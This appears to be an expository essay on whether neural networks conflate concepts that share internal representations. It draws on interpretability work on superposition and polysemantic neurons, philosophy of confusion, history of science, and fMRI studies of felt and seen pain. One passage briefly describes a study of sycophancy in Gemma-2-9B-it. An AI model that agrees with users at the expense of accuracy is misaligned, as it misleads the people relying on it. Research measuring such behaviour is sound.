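# Does shared internal representation imply that a model conflates the concepts it shares?

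## What it means to share a representation and what it means to conflate

Two concepts share a representation when a neural network encodes them, wholly or partly, in the same components. This is common in both image and language networks. Sometimes the network conflates the two concepts, meaning that it treats them as one, and sometimes it still distinguishes them. The difference matters to anyone trying to infer from a network's internals what it has detected in its input, because a component that represents two concepts does not by itself show which one is present.

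The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described one of its neurons that responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. They examined it with feature visualization, a method that adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not picking up some subtle property common to them all. (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has since argued that the field misread evidence of this kind.)

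InceptionV1 distinguishes cats from cars, at least when labelling photographs, even though the neuron does not. The network has separate output labels for the two and could not label photographs accurately if it routinely confused them.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, which in InceptionV1 turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. For any input, the activations of a layer's *n* neurons form a list *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), which is a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space.

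A direction is a vector *d* in that space. To measure how strongly an activation *a* points along it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results: *d*·*a* = *d*₁*a*₁ + … + *d*ₙ*a*ₙ. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a one in one position and zeros elsewhere. Olah's *What is a Linear Representation?* traces the idea that directions carry meaning to a famous result with word vectors, King − Man + Woman = Queen. Adding the difference Woman − Man to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen", so one direction represents the same difference across several words.

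A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes and can use, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) notes that people in machine learning use the word both for the vehicle, the physical or numerical thing that does the representing, and for the content, what that thing represents. Here it always means the content. "These two concepts share a neuron" is a statement about vehicles, while "the network confuses these two concepts" is a statement about contents and what the network does with them. A polysemantic neuron, which responds strongly to inputs that seem unrelated, is a single vehicle that appears to have several contents.

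Current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Many of these additions come from neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector multiplied by its activation. We can therefore study both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The two need not match, as a later example will show.

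Researchers have two basic ways to study a feature, probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, for instance by finding a direction *w* and a threshold *b* such that *w*·*a* exceeds *b* when the property is present. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, replacing *a* with *a* + *αd* for some strength *α*, to see how the output changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron is in effect a steering vector that the context switches on. A readout is any computation that extracts a feature from an activation. A probe is a readout that researchers add from outside the network. The network's later layers have their own readouts, which may extract more or less than the probe does.

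### An argument about dog heads and car fronts

In an online discussion of how networks pack features together, one participant imagined a network with a single feature that detects both dog heads and car fronts. The two rarely appear in the same training picture, so sharing a feature need not hurt the network's performance in training. The participant concluded that dog heads and car fronts are "the same thing" to this network. It has not learned to distinguish them, and it would fail on a wider range of pictures, where the two can appear together.

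Another participant disagreed. A network that has to encode two features in a single number can, with suitable weights, reconstruct both almost perfectly as long as they never occur together. If it can reconstruct each feature, it can tell them apart, and they remain two things in its ontology, the set of things and distinctions it uses to describe the world.

A single number can record both which of two features is active and how strongly. The proponent of the first view objected that if the number simply rises with the amount of dog head or of car front, no later layer can recover which was there unless another feature carries that information. The reply was a construction that avoids this problem. Let *X* and *Y* be the strengths of the two features, with one always zero and the other drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For some large number *μ*, store *Z* = *Y*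 − *μ* when *Y* is active and *Z* = *X* + *μ* when *X* is active. A later layer can identify the active feature from the sign of *Z*. With *μ* = 100, if *Z* is −99.3, then *X* is zero and *Y* is 0.7, and if *Z* is 100.7, then *Y* is zero and *X* is 0.7. The chance of an error is negligible, because a normal variable with variance 1 is almost never 100 or more away from its mean.

The first participant accepted the construction and made a narrower claim, that such a network is fitted to the kind of data it was trained on rather than confused, and has a concept for which people have no short description. The second conceded that the example showed only what is possible, and that a real network trained on such data might do something else.

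Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different inputs in mind. A dissociating case is an input on which one concept applies and the other does not, such as a picture with a dog head and no car. The rising number fails on exactly these cases. The coded number *Z* handles them perfectly but fails on pictures that contain both, because it has no code for them. This second failure is interference, the error that one stored feature causes in the reading of another. It does not indicate that the network treats the two concepts as one.

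### Conflation, for a task and a range of inputs

A model conflates two concepts, for a given task and range of inputs, if it treats them as one even on inputs where only one of them applies. The range has to include such inputs, because otherwise a model that merges the concepts behaves the same as one that keeps them separate. The difference between the concepts also has to matter for the task. A network that detects overexposed photographs should treat cats and cars alike, so it doesn't conflate them by doing that. Because the definition concerns how the model handles a task, it doesn't apply to a neuron or a direction taken alone.

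A network can give the same wrong answer from quite different internal states, and Yetman's account of representation helps distinguish them. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state *R* of a system to represent something *z*: *R* carries information about *z*; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*; and *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Here, let *z* be the answer to "which of the two concepts applies?" over a set of dissociating cases.

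At the lowest level, the difference is absent from the network's state. Yetman measures information as mutual information, *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z*|*R*), where *H*(*z*) is the average surprise at learning *z* and *H*(*z*|*R*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already has *R*. If half the pictures show dog heads and half show car fronts, *H*(*z*) is one bit. A state that always reveals which kind of picture was shown carries the whole bit, while a state that is equally likely with either kind carries none, and no readout can recover the answer from it. The raw picture contains the difference, so if the difference is absent, the network has lost it, and a claim of absence must specify by which layer. In practice, "absent" also has to cover traces too faint for any later computation to use.

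A model's representation can also contain a difference that the model doesn't use. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nothing a person does when navigating by the map depends on the ink, so for that person the map does not represent the ink, although a chemist could recover that information. Like the chemist, a researcher with a probe may find information that plays no part in what the model does.

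Finally, the network may use the difference in some tasks and not in others. A language model might define two legal terms correctly and still swap them when it summarises a contract. Evidence that a network uses a representation comes from its effects on later neurons and on behaviour. Olah and colleagues supported their claim that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves by showing that the later neurons that take input from them detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Yetman's practical test is to alter *R* and see whether behaviour changes as one would expect from *R*'s supposed content.

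Conflation can occur at all three levels, but the remedies differ. A new readout may be enough to recover a difference that is present in the representation but unused. If the representation lacks the difference, the remedy is to change the network or take the information from an earlier layer.

### Why two concepts come to overlap

The most discussed reason for overlap is that a network has more features to store than dimensions to store them in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the standard account, in which a network gives its features overlapping directions, with some interference as a result. This works well when features are rare. If two unrelated features each occur independently in 5% of inputs, they occur together, and risk colliding, in only 0.25%, or one input in 400. Overlap that exists only to save space is no evidence of conflation,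 because it is useful only if later layers can still separate the features.

Two concepts may also have something real in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active on two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts, the neuron adds the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. The cat-and-car neuron may be another example. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

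An observer may not recognise the common part. A direction that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, and a researcher who knew no thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. Or the common part may simply make the calculation easier. A network can multiply *x* by *y* by computing (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Some of its neurons will then respond when either quantity is large, even though the network has only two quantities to store and enough room for both.

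Concepts can also share a representation because they nearly always occur together in the training data, whereas storage economy favours sharing between features that seldom do. Cars are usually on roads, so a system could perform adequately for a long time with its concepts of car and road mixed up. The error would show only in an unusual case, such as driving a car on the moon. Training includes few or no examples of one concept without the other, so the network has little pressure to learn the difference. Overlap from this source is a reason to expect conflation on unfamiliar inputs.

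In the remaining case, true identification, the network has one concept where a person has two, even though its training inputs separated them. If a classifier is trained only to sort pictures into animals and vehicles, its training pictures will include thousands of cats without dogs and dogs without cats, but it does not need to tell them apart. Whether this is a fault depends on what people later want from the network. A single concept works well for the original sorting, but it counts as conflation if someone wants the network to pick out cats.

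The reasons can operate together, and measuring the overlap does not reveal which of them produced it. A 30-degree angle between two directions could arise because the network was short of space or because the two concepts always appeared together in its training data.

### Where else the difference may be

Even if two concepts overlap completely in one neuron or layer, the model may not conflate them, because that neuron or layer is only part of the network's state. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and another responds to cars and dogs. A cat produces the pattern (1, 0), a car (1, 1) and a dog (0, 1). Although each neuron is ambiguous on its own, the three patterns differ, so a later neuron that takes input from both can pick out any one of the three by adding or subtracting their activations.

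Language models have more places where a distinction between two concepts could be stored. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, unless later ones cancel it, so two concepts that coincide in one layer's output may still differ in the stream that the next layer reads. The difference may also be stored at another token. For example, a model could represent that a text is about a cat at the word "cat" but not at the final full stop, where a researcher is measuring, and still retrieve it from the earlier position when needed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes two case studies of the circuits that models use to disambiguate a neuron's different meanings, and describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

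A neuron can have several meanings that rarely collide. Shone and Dunlap accept that single neurons become active on unrelated inputs, but in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment only about 1% of the time or less. If context nearly always determines which meaning applies, a list of everything that activates a neuron will overstate how much the network conflates concepts.

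Separate representations also don't guarantee that a model distinguishes two concepts. A model can encode them in directions with zero overlap and still conflate them in its answers, if the computation that produces the answer adds the two together and ignores which one contributed. A probe would easily separate the concepts, but the model would get the dissociating cases wrong.

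## How cognitive science tells merged concepts from overlapping brain activity

Philosophers and psychologists had to decide whether a person has one concept or two long before anyone looked inside a neural network. They could not see the person's internal representations, so they relied on what the person said and got wrong. Brain imaging later gave researchers a partial view of these representations, and for some years many of them inferred that two experiences were alike because both activated the same part of the brain.

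### One idea for two ants

In the book *Confusion* (2002), the philosopher Joseph Camp analysed what happens when someone mistakes two things for one. Camp's main example is Fred, who buys an ant colony. *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (2011), a blog post by someone who took Camp's seminar, retells the story. The seller says that the colony has one big ant and many small ones, and Fred names the big one Charley. The colony actually has two big ants, A and B, and Fred goes on to say and infer many things about "Charley".

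Suppose Ant A is sitting by the water dish while Ant B, in a tunnel, has a damaged leg. Fred has glimpsed both but thinks they are one ant, Charley. He believes that Charley is by the dish and that Charley has a damaged leg, so he concludes that an ant with a damaged leg is by the dish. There is no such ant, although each of his observations was accurate about one of the two and his reasoning is valid in form.

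Fred has a single idea for both ants, A and B, so he cannot falsely believe that A is B, which would require a separate idea of each. Camp argues that confusion in general does not consist in believing falsehoods. It is also not a kind of ambiguity. Someone who uses "bank" for both riverbanks and financial institutions has two ideas and one word, and can say which one they mean. Fred cannot say which ant he means by "Charley" because he has no way to think of either ant separately.

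Camp concludes that Fred's statements about Charley are neither true nor false, but that his arguments can still be valid or invalid. To define validity without truth, Camp imagines two authorities who know the colony well, Sam, who takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and Sal, who takes it to mean Ant B. A simple statement gets the value *yes* if at least one authority accepts it and neither rejects it, *no* if at least one rejects it and neither accepts it, *yes-and-no* if they disagree, and a question mark if neither has an answer. An argument is valid if the conclusion's value always includes a *yes* when every premise's value does, and never includes a *no* when no premise's value does.

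MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion* points out a flaw in this scheme, which the two ants can illustrate. Sam accepts "Charley is by the dish" and Sal rejects it, so the statement gets *yes-and-no*. "Charley has a damaged leg" also gets *yes-and-no*, because Sal accepts it and Sam rejects it. Both authorities would reject the combined statement that Charley is by the dish and has a damaged leg. But under Camp's rules, the value of a combined statement depends on the values of its parts, so this one also gets *yes-and-no*. MacFarlane's remedy is to evaluate every statement from one authority's perspective at a time, which makes the combined statement false from both perspectives.

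The flaw illustrates conflation. The value *yes-and-no* records that the authorities disagreed but not which of them accepted the statement, and no later calculation can recover that. Fred's beliefs about Charley similarly don't record which ant each fact came from. He does well with any single fact but goes wrong when he combines facts from different ants, so questions that require combining facts are likely to reveal his conflation.

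Camp and MacFarlane disagree about what kind of claim we make when we call Fred confused. Camp thinks we are deciding how to judge his reasoning, not describing his mind. MacFarlane replies that calling someone confused can describe how their mind works without reporting any belief, as a diagnosis of dyslexia does. Fred has one mental file folder that receives information from two sources. If he had two folders and often put papers in the wrong one, we could fairly accuse him of equivocating.

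MacFarlane's view is more useful here because it separates two mechanisms that can produce the same mistake. Someone who has two concepts but sometimes stores information under the wrong one needs only to sort it more carefully. Fred has a single concept for both ants, so he would have to form a second one. Even then he could not sort his old information, because nothing in it shows which ant it concerns.

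### When heat and temperature were one

Fred's confusion concerns two individual ants, but people can also merge two general concepts, and whole scientific communities have done so. The psychologists Susan Carey and Marianne Wiser investigated one such case in *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983). In *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* (2022), Carey recalls reading a remark by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that physicists did not distinguish heat from temperature before Joseph Black, in the eighteenth century. She asked Kuhn how he knew, and how a concept that mixed the two could have worked in anyone's thinking. Kuhn answered that he was repeating other historians and that, as far as he knew, nobody had seriously tackled these questions. He suggested she read a seventeenth-century treatise by the Florentine Academy, which reported the first systematic experiments with thermometers.

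Heat is an extensive quantity, so two equal cups of hot water hold twice as much heat as one. Temperature is intensive and stays the same when we pour the two cups into one jug. Since Black, physicists have defined each quantity partly through the other, and a concept that covers both makes no sense in any later theory.

The Florentines, who called themselves the Experimenters, thought of heat and cold as two substances. They added one or the other to materials and recorded how the materials expanded, contracted, froze, melted or boiled. Wiser and Carey at first took "degree of heat" to mean the temperature of the material, but the tables in the treatise made no sense that way. Wiser noticed on about the thirtieth reading that the thermometer was outside the material. The Experimenters were using it to measure the strength of the source of heat or cold.

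The numbers on their thermometers had no fixed meaning either. Some instruments had 400 degrees and others 100. The makers matched instruments of the same type to one another but tied none of them to a fixed point such as the freezing point of water. The Experimenters often judged the strength of a source by how quickly the reading changed. That speed depends on both how hot the source is and how readily heat flows out of it, so it mixes heat and temperature, which Black later separated. The Experimenters did not measure temperature, and units of heat such as the calorie came much later.

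This history suggests three signs of a merged concept. First, people who have the merged concept cannot ask certain questions. Melting ice takes in heat while its temperature stays at the melting point, but someone with a single concept for heat and temperature cannot wonder how something can take in heat without getting hotter, because the question would seem to contradict itself. Second, people switch between measuring one quantity and measuring the other without noticing. Third, an interpreter who replaces the old term with either modern term finds that some passages no longer make sense.

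Carey, Wiser and Carol Smith found the same kind of merger in young children's ideas of weight and density. *On differentiation*, a case study of children aged three to nine, aimed to specify how such an undifferentiated concept is represented and in what sense the later concepts develop from it. Its model came from the history of science. Carey and her colleagues also showed that young children do distinguish weight from size, contrary to Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder's claim, but don't distinguish weight from density. Evidence that someone has merged two concepts is therefore not enough to show which two.

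Mistakes can also mislead because people who have a distinction but fail to apply it can make the same errors as people who lack it. Young children reliably judge that the sun, cars and lamps are alive. Carey traces this to a concept that does not distinguish being alive from being real, active or present, while "dead" covers things that are asleep, inactive or absent. Children normally replace this concept between about five and ten or twelve, as they build a first theory of how living bodies work. Some elderly people make the same errors because they do not always apply the distinction. Carey and her colleagues showed that these people had not lost the theory they built as children, and that their scores on tests of executive function, the mental control people use to switch between rules and hold back a first response, explained the effect of ageing on these judgments.

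Knowing facts is no better as evidence that someone draws a distinction. Carey and Susan Johnson tested ten adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that lowers general intelligence but leaves language relatively intact. The adults performed like typical thirteen-year-olds on vocabulary and facts about animals, but like four-year-olds on tests of the concepts that children build between those ages. They had learned many facts stated with the words "animal" and "alive" without acquiring the concept that older children use those words to express.

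### Felt pain and seen pain in the same regions

Brain imaging researchers reasoned in the other direction, from brain activity to concepts. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and gives a single number for each. The traditional analysis tests each voxel separately to see whether it is more active in one condition than in another.

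Many such studies found that two regions become active both when people feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. One is the anterior insula, a part of the cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. The other is the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Researchers took the overlap as evidence that we understand another person's pain by activating the circuits that represent our own. Other findings fitted this theory of shared experience. Watching someone in pain can make our own pain worse, and a placebo given for our own pain can also reduce our response to another person's.

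*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) gives reasons to doubt that the overlap has much to do with pain. In a survey of more than 3,500 imaging studies, these two regions were among the most frequently active in tasks of every kind. Parts of the cingulate that supposedly encode pain also become active in people born unable to feel it. Recordings from individual neurons there have found that only a small minority respond to pain, while others respond to attention, reward or movement.

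Even activity related to pain can overlap without a common code. A voxel contains a very large number of neurons, and if one group responds to felt pain and another to seen pain, the voxel's signal rises in both cases. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, add that the traditional analysis uses smoothed images. Smoothing averages each voxel with its neighbours, which blurs fine differences between them.

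In a hypothetical region of two voxels, felt pain raises activity in the first by 3 units and in the second by 1, while seen pain raises the first by 1 and the second by 3. Both voxels are active in both conditions, and the region's average rises by 2 each time, so the traditional analysis shows complete overlap. But subtracting the second voxel's increase from the first's gives +2 for felt pain and −2 for seen pain, which distinguishes the two conditions.

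Multivariate analysis looks for combinations of this kind. A computer assigns each voxel a weight so that the weighted sum predicts something, such as how much pain a person reports. This is the same kind of probe used on neural networks, with voxels in place of neurons. Krishnan and colleagues proposed three requirements for treating such a pattern as a representation of pain. It should rise and fall with the pain people report, it should not respond to experiences that are unpleasant but painless, and it should work for several kinds of pain. Researchers need a good pattern for each experience before they can learn anything by comparing the two.

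### Two patterns that change separately

For their main experiment, Krishnan and colleagues scanned 28 people in two sessions on different days. In one, a device heated the skin of the left forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C for 11 seconds. In the other, they looked at pictures of hand and foot injuries at three levels of severity and imagined the injuries happening to them. Participants rated the intensity of every trial on the same scale in both sessions, and the average ratings for the two sessions were nearly identical.

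The team then measured two patterns spread across the brain. The first was the Neurologic Pain Signature, which team members Choong-Wan Woo and Tor Wager had helped build from earlier data on painful heat. The second was a new pattern that the team trained to predict the ratings of the pictured injuries, leaving out one participant each time and testing the pattern on that person.

A pattern's accuracy was the percentage of participants in whom it responded more strongly to the highest level of heat or injury than to the lowest. The heat pattern was accurate for heat in all 28 people (100%), but for pictures of injuries in only 32%. The picture pattern was 100% accurate for pictures and 64% accurate for heat. Neither the 32% nor the 64% differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance. The two patterns' weights were almost uncorrelated across 104,360 voxels (−0.03).

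Krishnan and colleagues describe this result as separate modifiability, a criterion from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Two processes are separately modifiable if researchers can change each without changing the other. If both patterns measured only a common process such as arousal or attention, anything that changed one would change the other too. Finding only that the picture pattern hardly changed with heat would be weak evidence, because that pattern might be a poor measure. But it responded strongly to pictures, so poor measurement in general cannot explain its weak response to heat.

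The team repeated the comparison inside the two regions where the activity overlapped. The weights of the two patterns were negatively correlated there, at −0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate. New patterns trained only on these regions could not predict one kind of pain from the other, with every accuracy below 54%. This last result is weaker evidence than the whole-brain result, because the local patterns for pictured injuries were poor even at detecting seen pain and could hardly be expected to detect felt pain as well. Their accuracy for seen pain was 71% in the insula and 57% in the cingulate, and the second figure is indistinguishable from chance.

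A classifier could also tell from brain activity alone whether the pain was in an arm or a leg, with 93% accuracy, and it did equally well for pictures of hands and feet. For felt pain, the voxels that distinguished the body parts were in areas that map the body's surface, but for pictures they were mostly in areas that Krishnan and colleagues associate with thinking about other people's minds. If people understood a picture of an injured foot by partly reactivating the experience of a hurt foot, these voxels should have been in the same areas for both.

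In a separate sample of 15 people, the heat pattern responded more to electric shocks than to pictures of pain in every participant. The picture pattern responded more to the pictures than to the shocks in 73% of participants, which could be due to chance in such a small group.

The experiment shows convincingly that the brain holds information about the two kinds of pain in different patterns, but it is less decisive about whether they also have something in common. Krishnan and colleagues trained each pattern on one kind of pain, and they acknowledge that the most sensitive test for a shared representation would train a pattern on both. Two processes can share one part even if each also has another part that changes separately. The placebo treatment reduced both kinds of response, which suggests that they do share a part.

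### Evidence for a common code

Other teams using multivariate methods did find shared patterns. *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2011 study in which Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues trained a classifier to detect painful heat on the hand from activity in the right insula. The classifier could then distinguish pictures of painful and painless situations, and one trained on the pictures could detect the heat. A classifier that is trained on one concept and works on the other is much stronger evidence of a common code than activity in the same place.

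Finding a shared code does not establish what the code represents. In a 2016 follow-up study, the shared pattern in the left anterior insula also appeared in response to disgust and unfair treatment. Pain, disgust and unfairness are all unpleasant, so the pattern may represent unpleasantness. If so, a classifier trained on any one of them could succeed on the others without detecting pain specifically.

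Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment with this problem in mind. They scanned 238 people who looked at pictures of limbs being injured, pictures of faces in pain, and harmless versions of both. A pattern trained on limbs distinguished painful from harmless limbs with 96% accuracy and painful from neutral faces with 69%. A pattern trained on faces scored 88% on faces and 78% on limbs. Each pattern worked better on its own kind of picture but still beat chance on the other, as we would expect if the brain's responses to the two kinds have some parts in common and some that differ.

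The team then trained a single general pattern on both kinds of picture. In a separate group of people who were feeling painful heat, it distinguished high from low heat with 94% accuracy. It distinguished upsetting pictures that showed no pain from neutral ones with only 59% accuracy. A pattern trained to detect negative emotion did not predict how much the heat hurt. Unpleasantness alone therefore does not explain why a pattern trained on people seeing pain also worked on people feeling it.

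Zhou's general pattern and the earlier picture pattern give different results for heat, although both teams built their pattern from brain activity while people watched others in pain. The weights of the two patterns are also almost uncorrelated (0.04). Since this can happen with two patterns for seen pain, a correlation near zero, such as the −0.03 between felt and seen pain, cannot by itself show that two patterns represent different things.

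Task differences may explain the disagreement. Krishnan's participants imagined each injury as their own and rated it, and every picture showed an injury. Zhou's participants only looked, and their painful pictures alternated with harmless ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier brain pattern for pictures may partly reflect the effort of taking another person's perspective. On this view, researchers had used one name, "vicarious pain", for two processes that the tasks engaged to different degrees.

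Differences between the people scanned may also matter. About a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone else in pain. Li and colleagues applied the heat pattern to scans of these people, whom they call responders, and of non-responders, taken while both groups looked at painful and harmless pictures. Nobody was in physical pain. The heat pattern responded more to the painful pictures than to the harmless ones in 45 of 57 responders (79%) but in only 25 of 43 non-responders (58%). Most people in an ordinary sample are non-responders, so an average over the whole sample could hide a shared representation that exists mainly in a minority. On these scans, Krishnan's pattern for seen pain worked reliably in only one of the conditions tested, when people imagined the injury happening to themselves, and its accuracy there was 61%.

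The same group then gave people real electric shocks in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025). An arrow showed whether the next shock would go to the participant or the experimenter, and lightning symbols showed how strong it would be. The experimenter received no shocks, though most participants thought she did. A classifier used activity in pain-related regions to tell the participant's trials from the experimenter's, and it was less accurate for responders than for non-responders. This suggests that the two kinds of trial produce more similar activity in responders.

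The direct tests of a shared code in that experiment are harder to interpret. A classifier trained on the participant's own pain could detect the experimenter's supposed pain in three of the eight regions tested. A classifier trained on the experimenter's supposed pain could detect the participant's own pain in all eight, but it was no better than chance at detecting the experimenter's. One possible explanation is that the cues produced a faint trace of the pattern for felt pain, which was enough to train the classifier but could be detected only when a real shock made it stronger. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, so the second classifier's high scores on the participant's own pain are weaker evidence for a shared code than they might seem.

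Together, these studies indicate that the brain can distinguish pain a person feels from pain they see in others. In some people and some tasks, the two probably also share a component that is more specific than general distress, but researchers have not settled how large it is.

### Social rejection and physical pain

A similar dispute concerns the pain of rejection. In 2011, Kross and colleagues scanned people while they looked at pictures of a former partner who had left them and pictures of a friend. The pictures of the former partner produced more activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate, which also respond to physical pain. They took this to mean that rejection and physical pain share a representation, which fits the way people talk about being hurt.

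Li and colleagues report that when researchers later applied the heat pattern to the same scans, it distinguished the former partner from the friend no better than chance. Woo and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the brain represents rejection and physical pain separately, even within the overlapping regions. Ethan Kross and Tor Wager co-wrote both the original study and the 2014 study that revised its claim.

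The revised conclusion has the same limit as the one about empathy. A pattern tuned to heat detects what is special to heat well, but may miss what heat and rejection have in common. A recent experiment on empathy for other people's social pain shows how much a pattern's results depend on what researchers train it to distinguish. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, showed 65 people videos of someone being excluded by others or separated from a loved one, along with happier and neutral scenes. One pattern, trained to distinguish both kinds of sad scene from the happier ones, could not tell exclusion from separation, scoring 53%. Another, trained on the same scans to tell exclusion from separation, scored 100%, and 97% in a second group of 35 people.

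The scans supported both patterns, so a researcher who had trained only the first might have concluded that the brain treats exclusion and separation alike, or, with only the second, that it keeps them apart. The 100% result needs some caution because the two sets of videos showed different events and participants found the separations more painful. The second pattern may reflect those differences rather than anything particular to exclusion.

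### What carries over to neural networks

The main argument against treating overlapping brain activity as evidence that two concepts are the same is that two experiences can activate the same voxel without activating any of the same neurons. This argument does not apply directly to artificial networks, because researchers can read the activation of every neuron exactly. When one neuron in a network responds to both cats and cars, the two concepts share that neuron. If the network still keeps them apart, researchers have to find where it does so, because imprecise measurement can't explain the overlap.

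Failing to find a difference is also stronger evidence that none exists in a network than in a brain. Brain studies work with noisy signals from a few dozen people, so a pattern may score at chance because the signal was weak. A network given the same input produces the same activations, and researchers can test it on thousands of dissociating cases. If a thorough search still finds no difference, most likely there is none or the readouts were of the wrong kind. Researchers can also change a network's activations directly, whereas these experiments changed only what people felt or saw. Separate modifiability in the pain studies therefore shows that two measured patterns respond to different inputs, but not that the brain relies on either of them when a person judges pain.

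The logic of these comparisons carries over to language models. A readout trained on one concept should first work on new examples of that concept, because otherwise its failure on a second concept means little. Researchers should then test it on the second concept, and repeat the process with the concepts swapped. If the readout works on both concepts, they have to check whether something broader explains the success, as unpleasantness might for pain and disgust. In a language model, a readout trained on lies might work on jokes because both are informal, or because both are false. The same activations can contain both a pattern that two concepts share and one that separates them, so it is worth training a readout for each pattern. Comparing the weights of two readouts is a poor substitute for these tests, and similarity measures for whole networks have other problems.

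Two networks with the same design but different training may differ, as responders and non-responders do among people, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Within a single model, two concepts might also merge on one kind of text but stay separate on most others, and an average over all inputs would hide the merging.

Finally, in the older studies, a test that separates the two concepts has to come from someone who already has both. Fred could not have suggested a test that compared the two ants, and the Florentines could not have asked why melting ice takes in heat without getting hotter. Even someone who has both concepts can easily test the wrong pair, as Piaget and Inhelder did with weight and size, and a model that passes a test on one distinction may still lack a closely related one.

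## Measuring the overlap and checking whether the difference can be read out

A researcher with examples of two concepts can measure how much a network's representations of them overlap, and test whether any readout can still distinguish them. Such a readout is easy to find when overlap is low, but one can still exist when overlap is high, so measuring overlap isn't enough to determine whether the network conflates the concepts.

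### The angle between two directions

The simplest measure uses difference-in-means directions. To find the direction for a concept, we average the activations on examples of the concept, average the activations on examples without it, and subtract the second average from the first. For two concepts with directions *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*d*ᴬ, *d*ᴮ) = (*d*ᴬ·*d*ᴮ) / (‖*d*ᴬ‖ ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

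Here ‖*d*‖ is the length of *d*. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Subtracting a neutral baseline is essential. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to play characters who agree with others for different reasons. The activations for two characters in the same situation had a cosine of about 0.99, mostly because the situation was the same. When the researchers subtracted the activation for a neutral character in that situation, the cosines between the characters' average activations fell to 0.63–0.87.

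The measured overlap also depends on which examples represent the absence of a concept. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares a direction for expressions of depression, found using sentences about some symptoms, with the direction for other symptoms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the squared cosine between the two directions averaged 0.80 when the contrasting sentences said that the symptom was absent, and 0.23 (a cosine of about 0.5) when they described someone flourishing.

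Two directions for the same concept can therefore be far from parallel. Before interpreting a cosine of 0.5 between two different concepts, a researcher should split each concept's examples by topic, compute a direction from each half, and measure the cosine between those two directions. If that is also about 0.5, the directions for the two concepts are about as similar as two directions for the same concept.

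A low cosine also needs a baseline. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√*n*, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along a small share of the available directions, so even unrelated concepts usually have a larger cosine than this. A better baseline is the cosine between each concept and an unrelated one, measured on texts of similar length and style.

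### Overlap between sets of directions

A single direction may leave out much of how a network represents a concept. Researchers can instead describe each concept by *k* directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, which together span a subspace. If the columns of the matrices *U*ᴬ and *U*ᴮ are these directions, the overlap between the subspaces is

Overlap(A, B) = (1/*k*) ‖*U*ᴬᵀ*U*ᴮ‖²

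We calculate the overlap by taking the dot product of every direction for A with every direction for B, squaring the results, adding them up and dividing by *k*. It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found their directions with conceptors, filters that keep the directions along which activations vary most and shrink the rest. The filter multiplies the activation's component along each direction by *r*/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the variance along that direction and *λ* sets how strongly the filter shrinks it. They fitted a conceptor to 100 pairs of opposing sentences for each of three concepts (sentiment, depression and political leaning) and compared the top 20 directions in every layer of five models.

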